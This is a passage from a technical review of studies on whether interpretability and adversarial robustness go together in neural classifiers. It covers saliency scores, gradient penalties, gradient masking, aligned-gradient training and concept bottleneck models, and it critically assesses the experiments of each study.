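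Two other popular scores gave contradictory results. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and tracks how fast the probability of the predicted class falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and tracks how fast the probability rises as those pixels are added back. On average, for every family of methods, the robust networks did better on deletion and the ordinary networks did better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to the robust networks' lower confidence in their predictions, which averaged 0.56 instead of 0.89 for the ResNet-50. Lower confidence makes the area under the probability curve smaller in both tests, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. A study that used only one of these scores would therefore have reached a conclusion about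 whether robustness helps or hurts saliency methods that depended on which score it chose.

Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, a method that trains on both clean and attacked images. These networks weaken the case for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and readable gradients. One had a clean accuracy of 77.3%, slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, and its plain gradient scored 48.9% on localisation, compared with 36.5% for the ordinary network and 54.1% for the adversarially trained one. It is less certain that the AdvProp networks are robust. Their reported accuracy under attack, 69.0% and 73.6%, is about twice that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The attack took only seven steps, and a result this unlikely should be checked with a stronger attack.

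None of these scores directly measures whether an explanation helps people. Nourelahi and colleagues say one of the most objective tests would be whether the maps improve people's performance at a task. But with 12 networks and up to nine methods each, such a study would have needed 104 comparisons, which they considered too expensive. The tests based on boxes would also give a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the background. The robust networks' better scores could therefore mean either that their gradients are more accurate explanations or that the networks rely more on the object.

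### Shapes and textures

Experiments with altered images suggest that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary networks. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, repainted photographs in the style of paintings, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. They tested each network on altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly. On Caltech-256, which has 257 object categories, an ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 16.8% of the altered images, while nine adversarially trained versions recognised between 19.8% and 22.5%. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has smaller images, where the ordinary network recognised 7.3% and the adversarially trained ones between 15.1% and 21.1%.

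Robust networks have lower clean accuracy, so they might do better only because the images they classify correctly are easier. Zhang and Zhu checked this with an ordinary network, which they undertrained until its clean accuracy was similar to the robust networks'. It recognised only 9.8% of the repainted Caltech images and 7.2% of the Tiny ImageNet ones, so low clean accuracy alone does not explain the result.

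Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, set the two cues against each other, with pictures such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. They counted only the cases in which a network named one of the two animals or objects. Averaged over three designs, ordinary networks chose the shape 25% of the time and robust networks 67%. Removing one cue at a time gave a similar result for the ResNet-50:

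| Images, all recognised by both networks before the change | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into patches and shuffled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Repainted in another style | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Reduced to black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Reduced to a silhouette | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The robust GoogLeNet was an exception, doing slightly worse than the ordinary one on repainted images. A network can also prefer shape without seeing as people do. The robust ResNet-50 recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes, and it scored 48.8% on images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, against 56.9% for the ordinary network.

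These experiments support Ilyas and colleagues' expectation that adversarial training pushes networks towards features people recognise. They also give researchers a usable summary of what a robust network depends on, which is outlines more than surfaces. That explains the network's behaviour as a whole, but it might not hold for its parts.

### What the units detect

Chen and colleagues found that robust networks contain fewer units that detect whole objects, even though these networks rely on shape. They used NetDissect, which labels a unit by comparing where it is active with regions that people have marked as objects, textures, colours and so on. In the robust networks, units often detected textures and colours instead of objects. Individual units had no strong preference for shape or texture, and units that NetDissect labelled as texture detectors could be very useful for recognising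 shapes. A network can evidently combine many simple signals into an outline without having a single unit that represents it.

The robust units also responded to fewer types of input, and the filters that feed them were generally smoother. The average variation between neighbouring weights in a filter fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet, an early image network, but rose slightly in the ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. The smooth filters in AlexNet's first layer blocked random noise that the network had not been trained on.

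Whether such units are easier to interpret depends on whether a researcher wants to name them or to explain the network's decisions. A unit that responds to a narrow range of inputs is easier to name, whether the name is "stripes" or "dog". Engstrom and colleagues' examples of recognisable features, stripes and red limbs, are of this kind. But a unit for dogs is more useful for explaining why the network answered "dog". With simpler units, the explanation has to describe the combined effect of many units, which may be hard to follow even if each one has a clear name.

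The loss of object detectors also bears on whether adversarial training purifies the features a network already has, as Allen-Zhu and Li argue, or replaces them. Units that respond to fewer types of input fit their account, because purification would remove a unit's mixture of unrelated patterns. A shift from objects to textures fits less well, since a purified car detector should still detect cars. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained an ordinary network further, whereas Chen and colleagues compared separately trained networks. That comparison shows that the mix of units differs, but not what happened to any particular unit.

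The studies of ImageNet networks are also less independent than they seem. Engstrom and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used the same training software and main settings, and both report a clean accuracy of 57.90% for their robust ResNet-50. Two members of Chen's team also worked on the later comparison of saliency methods, which lists the same accuracies under attack as Chen's paper for the robust AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Yet the two papers report different clean accuracies for GoogLeNet (43.57% and 50.94%) and ResNet-50. Some of these figures probably describe different versions of the networks, or one of the tables contains errors.

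### How strong the training attack has to be

The studies are hard to compare because they used different limits on the perturbation. If a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε is spread evenly over n pixel values, each value changes by ε/√n, so the same limit allows much smaller changes per value on a large image than on a small one. With ε = 3 and 150,528 values between 0 and 1, each changes by 0.0077, or about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This conversion is only a rough guide because an attack can concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

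| Study and data | Limit during training | Change per pixel value, out of 255 | Result for the robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras, Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.005 | at most 1.3 | Gradients follow edges, judged by eye |
| Tsipras, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | at most 4 | Gradients follow edges, judged by eye |
| Kim, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, up to 1.6 on a scale from −1 to 1 | about 3.7 at the highest setting | Gradients mark informative pixels better as the limit rises, with one exception |
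| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | about 2 | Reconstructions and single features become recognisable, judged mostly by eye |
| Nourelahi, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | about 2 | Gradient methods improve, CAM and GradCAM barely change, most covering methods get worse |
| Chen, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | about 2 | More reliance on shape, fewer object detectors |

Kim and colleagues' ℓ∞ limits are harder to determine. They report raising the limit from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002, which would mean training about 200 networks for each setting. They used only 21 values for the ℓ2 limit, and an ℓ∞ maximum of 0.04 would also give 21, so 0.4 is probably a misprint. The strongest ℓ∞ attack would then have been about 5 out of 255.

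Within these ranges, Kim and colleagues found no point at which more robustness made the gradients worse. Srinivas and colleagues did find one on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of gradient but scoring it by its similarity to an image generator's. Kim and colleagues may have stopped before reaching that point, or informative pixels and natural-looking gradients may respond differently to very strong training. The ImageNet studies can't settle this because each tested a single limit. All of these experiments used convolutional networks, and Nourelahi and colleagues explicitly left out transformers. Gorton and Lewis's more recent comparison with sparse autoencoders also used ResNets.

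Zhang and Zhu's networks are the clearest evidence that weak adversarial training is enough for some of the benefits. Their weakest ℓ∞ attack had a limit of 1, apparently out of 255. On Caltech-256, the network trained against it recognised 22.1% of the repainted images, compared with 19.8% for the network trained with a limit of 8. Its clean accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 66.4% for the network trained with the higher limit and 83.3% for the ordinary network. But under the attack that Zhang and Zhu used to measure robustness, its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 31.2% for the network trained with the higher limit. The network trained with a limit of 1 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a classifier that relies on shapes, but not for someone who has to keep attackers out.

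## Experiments that train for interpretability and then attack the model

Adversarial training often makes a network's raw gradients readable, but training for readable gradients does not necessarily make a network robust. A network could have sensible gradients on every photograph in its training set and still misclassify images that differ only slightly from those photographs. To test whether robustness improves, researchers add a term to the training loss that improves the network's gradients or saliency maps, then attack the trained network. Unlike the designers of concept bottleneck and prototype models, they do not change the architecture.

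A positive result can mislead for two reasons. Many of the added loss terms make gradients smaller as well as more readable, and smaller gradients make a network less sensitive to any small change in its input, so the robustness may not come from the interpretability. The training can also cause gradient masking, where the attack fails although the network is as easy to fool as before.

### Penalising large gradients

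Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that averaging noisy gradients to get a clearer saliency map may hide how sensitive the network really is to background pixels. They proposed training networks whose raw gradients are smooth to begin with, and expected these networks to resist attacks better too. Their loss is

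$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, with strength λ. Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the dot product of the perturbation and the gradient, so halving the gradient halves the increase in loss that a very small attack can cause. The penalty doesn't measure what people recognise, so any gain in readability is a side effect.

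Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST). They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with a version that aims for a chosen wrong label. The penalised networks resisted examples made to fool other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks once the perturbation size ε exceeded 0.3, the largest used in adversarial training. But Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that their networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which are the standard test of a defence.

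They also ran one of the few experiments with human subjects. Eleven people chose the most plausible labels for images that an attacker had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's label as the best one for 16.4% of the images made against a penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also judged the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable more often, but "reasonable" included images that they couldn't recognise as anything, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The results give some support to the idea that fooling a penalised network takes a more meaningful change, but the study left out adversarially trained networks, so it provides little evidence on whether the penalty is better for this than adversarial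 training.

### How gradient masking hides errors

Defensive distillation, one of the defences Ross and Doshi-Velez used for comparison, is a clear case of gradient masking. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant (here 50) before converting them to probabilities. They skip the division after training, so a lead of 2 for the correct class becomes a lead of 100.

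If there are only two classes, the probability of the wrong one drops from 12% to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the loss is proportional to this probability, so it becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the fast gradient attack adds nothing to the image. Yet multiplying every score by 50 never changes which score is highest. The network therefore makes the same decision on every image, attacked or not, and is exactly as easy to fool as it would be with the division left in.

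This happened to most of the attacked images for the distilled networks on MNIST and notMNIST. The networks no longer looked robust when Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations made for another network, or aimed for a particular wrong label, which gives a different gradient. The gradient penalty doesn't seem to cause the same failure. Attacks built from the penalised networks' gradients fooled other networks well, so those gradients must have been informative.

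Researchers suspect masking when accuracy stops falling as the attacker's limit increases, or when a one-step attack works better than one with many steps. Neither should happen if the attack is working properly. Masking can occur without either sign, so a careful evaluation also uses different kinds of attack. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, combines several attacks, including one that uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

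### Separating the size of a gradient from its direction

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to find out whether readability matters or only size. Their method, Interpretation Regularization, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;-\;\lambda_d\cos\big(g(x),\,I(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_m\|g(x)\|$$

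Here g(x) is the gradient of the correct class's score and I(x) is a target saliency map. The cosine is 1 when g(x) and I(x) point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so the first added term rewards a match with the target. The second added term keeps the gradient small. To make the best targets, Noack and colleagues took an adversarially trained network, averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image, and deleted the small values.

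They then varied the targets. In one control they scrambled the pixels of each map, which destroys its meaning but preserves the mean and spread of its values. In another they used no target and just penalised the gradients of all the classes. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, under a 40-step ℓ∞ attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
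|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Small gradients, no target | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Averaged maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Raw gradients from a robust network | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
| Averaged maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (the robust network) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

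Against the weaker attack, training with meaningless targets accounts for about 62% of the improvement over the ordinary network, so most of the benefit probably comes from small gradients. The share is only 13% against the stronger attack, so the content of the target matters much more.

In a further test on MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each target. The more pixels they scrambled, the smaller the networks' gradients became, but robust accuracy fell. Gradient size alone therefore can't easily explain all the results.

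This is good evidence that direction matters, but weaker evidence that readability does. Averaged maps from an ordinary network were no better as targets than scrambled ones. The useful targets all came from an adversarially trained network, and they may have passed on that network's robustness along with its readable gradients. Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy. Averaging improved the targets, and in the hardest MNIST test the new network reached 11.5% robust accuracy, compared with 5.5% for the network that supplied its targets. However, an average over 50 nearby points also contains more information about how the robust network behaves around each image. Readability ratings might have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but nobody rated the maps.

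Noack and colleagues don't present the method as a practical defence, since it requires first training a robust network, which is usually more robust than the one the method produces. Their robustness figures may also be slightly too high because they averaged the results of attacks from three random starting points. A stricter test would count an image as misclassified if any of the three attacks succeeded.

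### Training for stable maps

An explanation can also be robust, meaning it stays the same when an attacker perturbs the image. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that this stability protects the prediction. The proof uses CAM, a saliency method whose map for a class adds up to the network's score for that class.

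Suppose a network gives an image a score of 8 for "panda" and 2 for "gibbon". To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap of 6 by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. Because each map adds up to its score, the entries of the two maps must also change by at least 6 in total, or 3 per map on average. In general,

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

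where x′ is the attacked image, y the original label, y′ the wrong one, f the scores and I the maps. If no permitted perturbation can change the maps this much, none can change the label to y′. The proof needs both maps, and the experiments agree. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to keep only the correct class's map stable had 6.5% robust accuracy, compared with 27.0% for one trained to keep the other classes' maps stable as well.

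This directly links a robust explanation to a robust prediction, whether or not people can understand the explanation. The link would hold even for a map of meaningless speckle, provided that its entries added up to the score.

The training is also closer to adversarial training than its description suggests, because the network learns from attacked inputs. For each image, Boopathy and colleagues search for a perturbation within a fixed bound and penalise the change it causes in the maps. One version searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and another for the one that most increases the ordinary loss. The method can therefore show that stable maps are a useful training objective, but not that interpretability produces robustness without adversarial examples.

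On CIFAR-10, under a 200-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the better version of the network with stable maps reached 29.0% robust accuracy, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training did better at the limit used for training (89.0% to 84.5% at ε = 0.3), but its accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.4, compared with 38.5% for the network with stable maps.

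The CIFAR-10 comparison is unconvincing. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% with adversarial training at the same limit, though under a 20-step attack. Boopathy's ordinary network reached only 76.5% clean accuracy, compared with 95.0% for Noack's network of the same general type, so all of Boopathy's CIFAR-10 networks may have been poorly trained. Boopathy and colleagues also tested only 200 images, so each percentage has a margin of error of about six points.

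They checked for gradient masking, and their own networks' accuracy kept falling as they increased the limit and the number of steps. But the ordinary network's accuracy stayed at exactly 6.0% for every limit from 6/255 to 10/255, whereas Noack's 40-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01% at 8/255. An attack that fails on the last 6% of images against an undefended network is probably missing errors in the defended networks too.

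### Aligned gradients without adversarial examples

The best test of the reverse direction would use no attacked images, no robust network and no penalty on the size of the gradient. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, came close to this. They trained on clean images and asked the gradient of each class's score to point in a perceptually meaningful direction:

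$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

The sum runs over all the classes c, and g(x, c) is a direction that should make image x look more like class c. They tried four ways to choose it. Three of them simply point from the image towards an example of the class, which can be one arbitrary training image, the average of all the training images, or the image's nearest neighbour in that class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which can estimate both the small change that would make a noisy image xₜ more typical of images in general and the one that would make it more typical of a given class. The difference between the two is the change that makes the image more like that class in particular:

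$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues confirmed by eye that the trained networks had aligned gradients, and then attacked them with AutoAttack. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one arbitrary image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
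| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

AutoAttack doesn't rely on a single kind of gradient attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain robust accuracy this high. The experiment is therefore the strongest evidence that training for aligned gradients can make a network harder to fool. The effect also appeared with other architectures, with 100 classes instead of ten, and on Tiny ImageNet, although robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on Tiny ImageNet was only 5.5%.

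Adversarial training was still the better defence for the ResNet-18. The version trained against ℓ∞ attacks beat the diffusion-model version on all three measures. Ganz's method did better in settings that are difficult for adversarial training. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 61.0%, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points higher. It also beat adversarial training on STL, which has just 5,000 training images.

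The size of the gradient is still a complication, even though the loss does not depend on it. In the earlier example, the gradient is (3, 4) and realistic images lie along a horizontal line. At the image (2, 0), the score is 6 and the decision boundary is 6/5 = 1.2 away. If training turns the gradient towards the line by removing its vertical part, the gradient becomes (3, 0). The score is still 6, but the boundary is now 2 away, so the network is more robust because its gradient is shorter. The part that was removed had no effect on the scores of realistic images. Srinivas and colleagues describe this kind of change as off-manifold robustness.

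The simpler targets raise more doubt about whether readability is the cause. A classifier could score each class by minus half the squared distance between the image and the class average. The gradient of that score points from the image to the average, as the second target requires. Training with this target therefore pushes the network towards a smooth comparison with average images, which could make it more robust even if people can't make sense of its gradients. Using one arbitrary image per class instead of the average worked about as well. The diffusion model's targets worked better, but Ganz and colleagues also gave them a much larger weight in the loss (1.5 instead of 0.2), so the quality of the target isn't the only difference. Scrambled targets like Noack's would be a useful control.

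The most encouraging result for someone who wants both interpretability and robustness comes from adding Ganz and colleagues' term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 43.54% to 45.78%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.04% to 84.59%. Adding the term to ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.91 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points.

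### Defences guided by explanations

Other researchers use an explanation during training to decide which parts of the input a network should ignore. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) developed saliency-guided training to get cleaner saliency maps. The method repeatedly masks the features with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give the same output without them. *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) reports that this also improves robustness, and that adding adversarial training improves it further while preserving the quality of the maps. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead guides training with saliency maps, or with boxes and outlines drawn around the object.

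It isn't obvious why masking should stop an attacker. Saliency-guided training teaches a network to do without pixels that already have little influence, but it doesn't directly limit how strongly the network responds to the remaining pixels, which an attacker can change. Even if a network relies only on the pixels that show a panda, small changes to those pixels can still make it classify the image as a gibbon.

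*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem using LIME, a covering method that fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. The defence flags a feature as spurious if LIME gives it a large weight that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its weight is unstable. Training then masks the flagged features and penalises the network's gradients on them. A 2025 defence from an overlapping team used GradCAM for a similar purpose.

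On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 71.41% accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01, compared with 44.06% for their baseline. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the loss also includes adversarial training with the fast gradient method. A fair control would keep the adversarial training and the gradient penalty but choose the penalised features at random.

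The attack also seems weak. An ε of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, and Noack's attack reduced an ordinary network to 0.74% accuracy at 4/255, so 44% is surprisingly high for an undefended baseline. The attack may have taken too few steps, or ε may refer to rescaled pixel values. CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur or weather effects to CIFAR-10 images. Under nominally the same attack, the defended network scored 90.32% on images with Gaussian noise, almost 19 points more than on images without it. Noise should not make attacked images so much easier to recognise, which suggests that the two tests used different networks or settings.

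The same tests show that a weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. On foggy images at ε = 0.03, the defended network kept 57.48% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 2.01% under projected gradient descent. Wang and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so their defence has passed a much easier test than Ganz's.

### Resisting noise is easier than resisting an attacker

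Papers in this area sometimes use "robustness" to mean resistance to random noise or to errors in the training labels. A model can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds up 10,000 weak inputs, an attacker who shifts every input by 0.06 cuts accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%, while independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 only cuts it to 99.86%. Wrong training labels are a different problem, since they affect what the network learns but don't change the inputs it receives in use.

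Monosemantic features each respond to one recognisable property. Networks with such features are easier to describe, and the cleaner separation between features might help them cope with noisy inputs or labels. Whether they also resist attacks depends on responses that may be too weak to notice on ordinary images. A researcher who looked only at clean images could reasonably call some units in Allen-Zhu and Li's ordinary networks monosemantic, but each of these also contains a faint mixture of other patterns that an attacker exploits. Adding random noise or wrong labels would not reveal this weakness, because neither lines up with the mixture as an attack does.

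## Robustness comparisons of models built to be interpretable

Concept bottleneck models, prototype networks and decision trees make at least part of a decision readable by design. Most image and audio versions still use an ordinary neural network to turn the input into the readable concepts or comparisons, and an attacker can target that network like any other. Being readable therefore doesn't necessarily make these models harder to fool, although people often assume it does.

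### Conflicting findings on concept bottlenecks

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Rasheed et al., 2024) found that concept bottleneck models could be more accurate under weak to moderate attacks than networks that predict the label directly, especially when the models learned the concepts before the labels. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha et al., 2023) found that small perturbations can easily change the predicted concepts, and argued that the concept layer gives attackers a new target. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) argued that these results conflict mainly because Rasheed's team looked at the final labels while Sinha's looked at the concepts.

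Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose a model scores three concepts from 0 to 1 (curved beak, short neck and short legs) and answers "hawk" if the scores total more than 1.8. A photograph of a hawk scores 0.9 on each, totaling 2.7. An attack that cuts the beak score to 0.1 leaves a total of 1.9, so the label is still right, but anyone who reads the concept scores will think the bird has a straight beak. A different attack might lower all three scores to 0.55. Every concept still counts as present, but the total is 1.65, so the label is wrong.

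### A bottleneck model for music

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) report one of the more encouraging results. They attacked networks that rate the emotion in film music excerpts on eight scales, such as fear, tenderness and tension. The black-box network predicted these ratings directly from a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The bottleneck model first predicted seven musical qualities, including melodiousness and dissonance, and then calculated each emotion rating as a weighted sum of them.

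To test whether a narrow layer of seven numbers could by itself make a network more robust, Hoedt and colleagues trained a control with the same layer but without teaching it the musical qualities. They also adversarially trained versions of the black-box network and the control. Under attack, errors grew much more in the standard versions of these two networks than in the bottleneck model, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained versions. The control's results make it unlikely that the narrow layer alone explains the bottleneck model's robustness.

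The bottleneck model was less accurate on unmodified music. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.73 for the black-box network and 0.70 for the control. The adversarially trained networks reached 0.67 and 0.66, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy about as much as adversarial training did, but it did not require computing attacks during training.

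However, the bottleneck model also learned from ratings of musical qualities for 5,000 excerpts, while the emotion dataset had only 360. The extra music could have improved robustness even if the qualities had been meaningless to people. The larger dataset also contains all 360 emotion excerpts, so the bottleneck model had already trained on the test excerpts unless the team held them back. A fairer control would be a model trained on some other task with the same 5,000 excerpts.

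The attack's step size was also badly chosen. The attack could change each input value by at most 0.001 but moved in steps of 0.002, cutting the change back to the limit after each step. The first step therefore pushed a value to one limit, and each later step either left it there or moved it to the opposite limit. The attack never tested anything in between, so it could miss the most damaging perturbation. Hoedt and colleagues chose these settings with a search for effective attacks, so the attack did do damage, but a smaller step might have done more. They used the same step size in adversarial training and included attacked examples only in every fifth pass through the data. A model with better adversarial training might have beaten the bottleneck model.

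The significance test has 359 degrees of freedom, which implies 360 paired measurements, presumably 36 test excerpts in each of ten training runs. Excerpts processed by the same network aren't independent evidence about a training method, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is. The difference was large enough that it may remain significant in a test based on the ten runs.

The error measure also exaggerates some failures. The human ratings lie between 0 and 1, but attacks could push the predictions far outside that range. Users could cut the predictions off at 0 and 1, which might remove much of the difference between the models.

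### Changing the picture or changing the concepts

Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of perturbation using an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. They added a concept layer inside the generator so that they could make either what they call a geometric change, by adding noise to the latent code, or a semantic change, by switching individual concepts on and off before the generator produced the picture. They gave the resulting pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck model built on the same pretrained network.

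The study used three measures. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change, and decision function sensitivity is how far the bottleneck model's own concept scores move. Decision function sensitivity tracked label changes more consistently than the concept flip rate did, probably because the model gives some concepts little weight.

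They also calculated certified radii with randomized smoothing, adding the noise to the latent code instead of the image. No change to the code shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the size of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that get the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.10 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.128. In practice, the calculation uses cautious estimates of the two shares from 1,000 copies.

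The main results for CUB, a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species, were:

| Test on generated bird pictures | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by latent noise of strength 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Predictions changed by flipping 5 of 15 concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Average certified latent radius, σ = 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Accuracy under a latent-space attack, limit 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
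| Accuracy under a concept-space attack, limit 0.03 | 44% | 41% |
| Accuracy under a concept-space attack, limit 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |

The bottleneck model changed its prediction more often in all nine comparisons with random perturbations, but only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even that result is uncertain, because the five samples of pictures could overlap. When an attacker searched for the worst change, the bottleneck model did better if the change was to the latent code but worse if it was to the concepts. That fits the idea that a bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but gives attackers another target. However, Zhang and colleagues used only one attack, so gradient masking could account for part of the bottleneck model's advantage.

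For both models, the certificates covered fewer than 0.01 flipped bird concepts on average, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes like CIFAR-10's, they covered about three flips at the strongest smoothing. The two models were almost equally stable on RIVAL-10, where latent noise changed at most 0.02% of their predictions on average. Their certified latent radii were also nearly identical, but this is weak evidence of equal robustness. When all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius depends only on the noise level and the number of copies, so it can't distinguish one very stable network from another.

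A changed prediction can be correct in these tests. If the generator redraws a yellow bird with red wings and a different beak, it may have drawn a different species. The strongest latent noise changed an average of 4.1 of the 15 bird concepts and about 93% of both models' predictions. The flip rate therefore counts appropriate responses to a different picture along with failures of robustness. Human labels for the altered pictures would help separate the two.

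Zhang and colleagues added ten classes to RIVAL-10 that resembled the existing ones, to find out when bottlenecks help. With latent noise of strength 0.5, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed 9.9% of its predictions and its bottleneck version changed 7.4%. The researchers conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. But in their test of another network, DenseNet-161, the bottleneck version changed more of its predictions than the ordinary version (12.2% versus 9.1%). Increasing the number of concepts didn't consistently help either.

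Zhang and colleagues also built their bottleneck models differently from the music model. They attached a concept layer to a pretrained network and kept that network fixed, so learning the concepts couldn't change how it processed pixels. In the music model, the whole network learned the musical qualities and the emotions together. If concepts make a network more robust by changing the features it learns, only the music model could have benefited. Training both types on the same data could test this.

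### Measuring distance in concept space

The readable last layer of a bottleneck model makes one part of an attack easy to calculate. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, considers models that calculate each class score as a weighted sum of the concepts. If the correct class y has score s_y and weights w_y, and another class t has score s_t and weights w_t, the shortest change in the concepts that makes the scores equal has length

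$$\|\delta\|=\frac{s_y-s_t}{\|w_y-w_t\|}$$

This is again the distance to a linear classifier's boundary, measured in concepts instead of pixels. Sridhar trained a model on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and reports that a change of length 0.46 was typically enough to alter its prediction, which is less than half the length of switching a single concept from 0 to 1.

To make such attacks harder, Sridhar added a term to the training loss that rewards longer distances. The defence, SPECTRA, supposedly raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. These two claims come from different versions of the model:

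| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The version with a distance of 14.30 lost a little accuracy, while the one with a distance above 4,200 lost more than ten percentage points.

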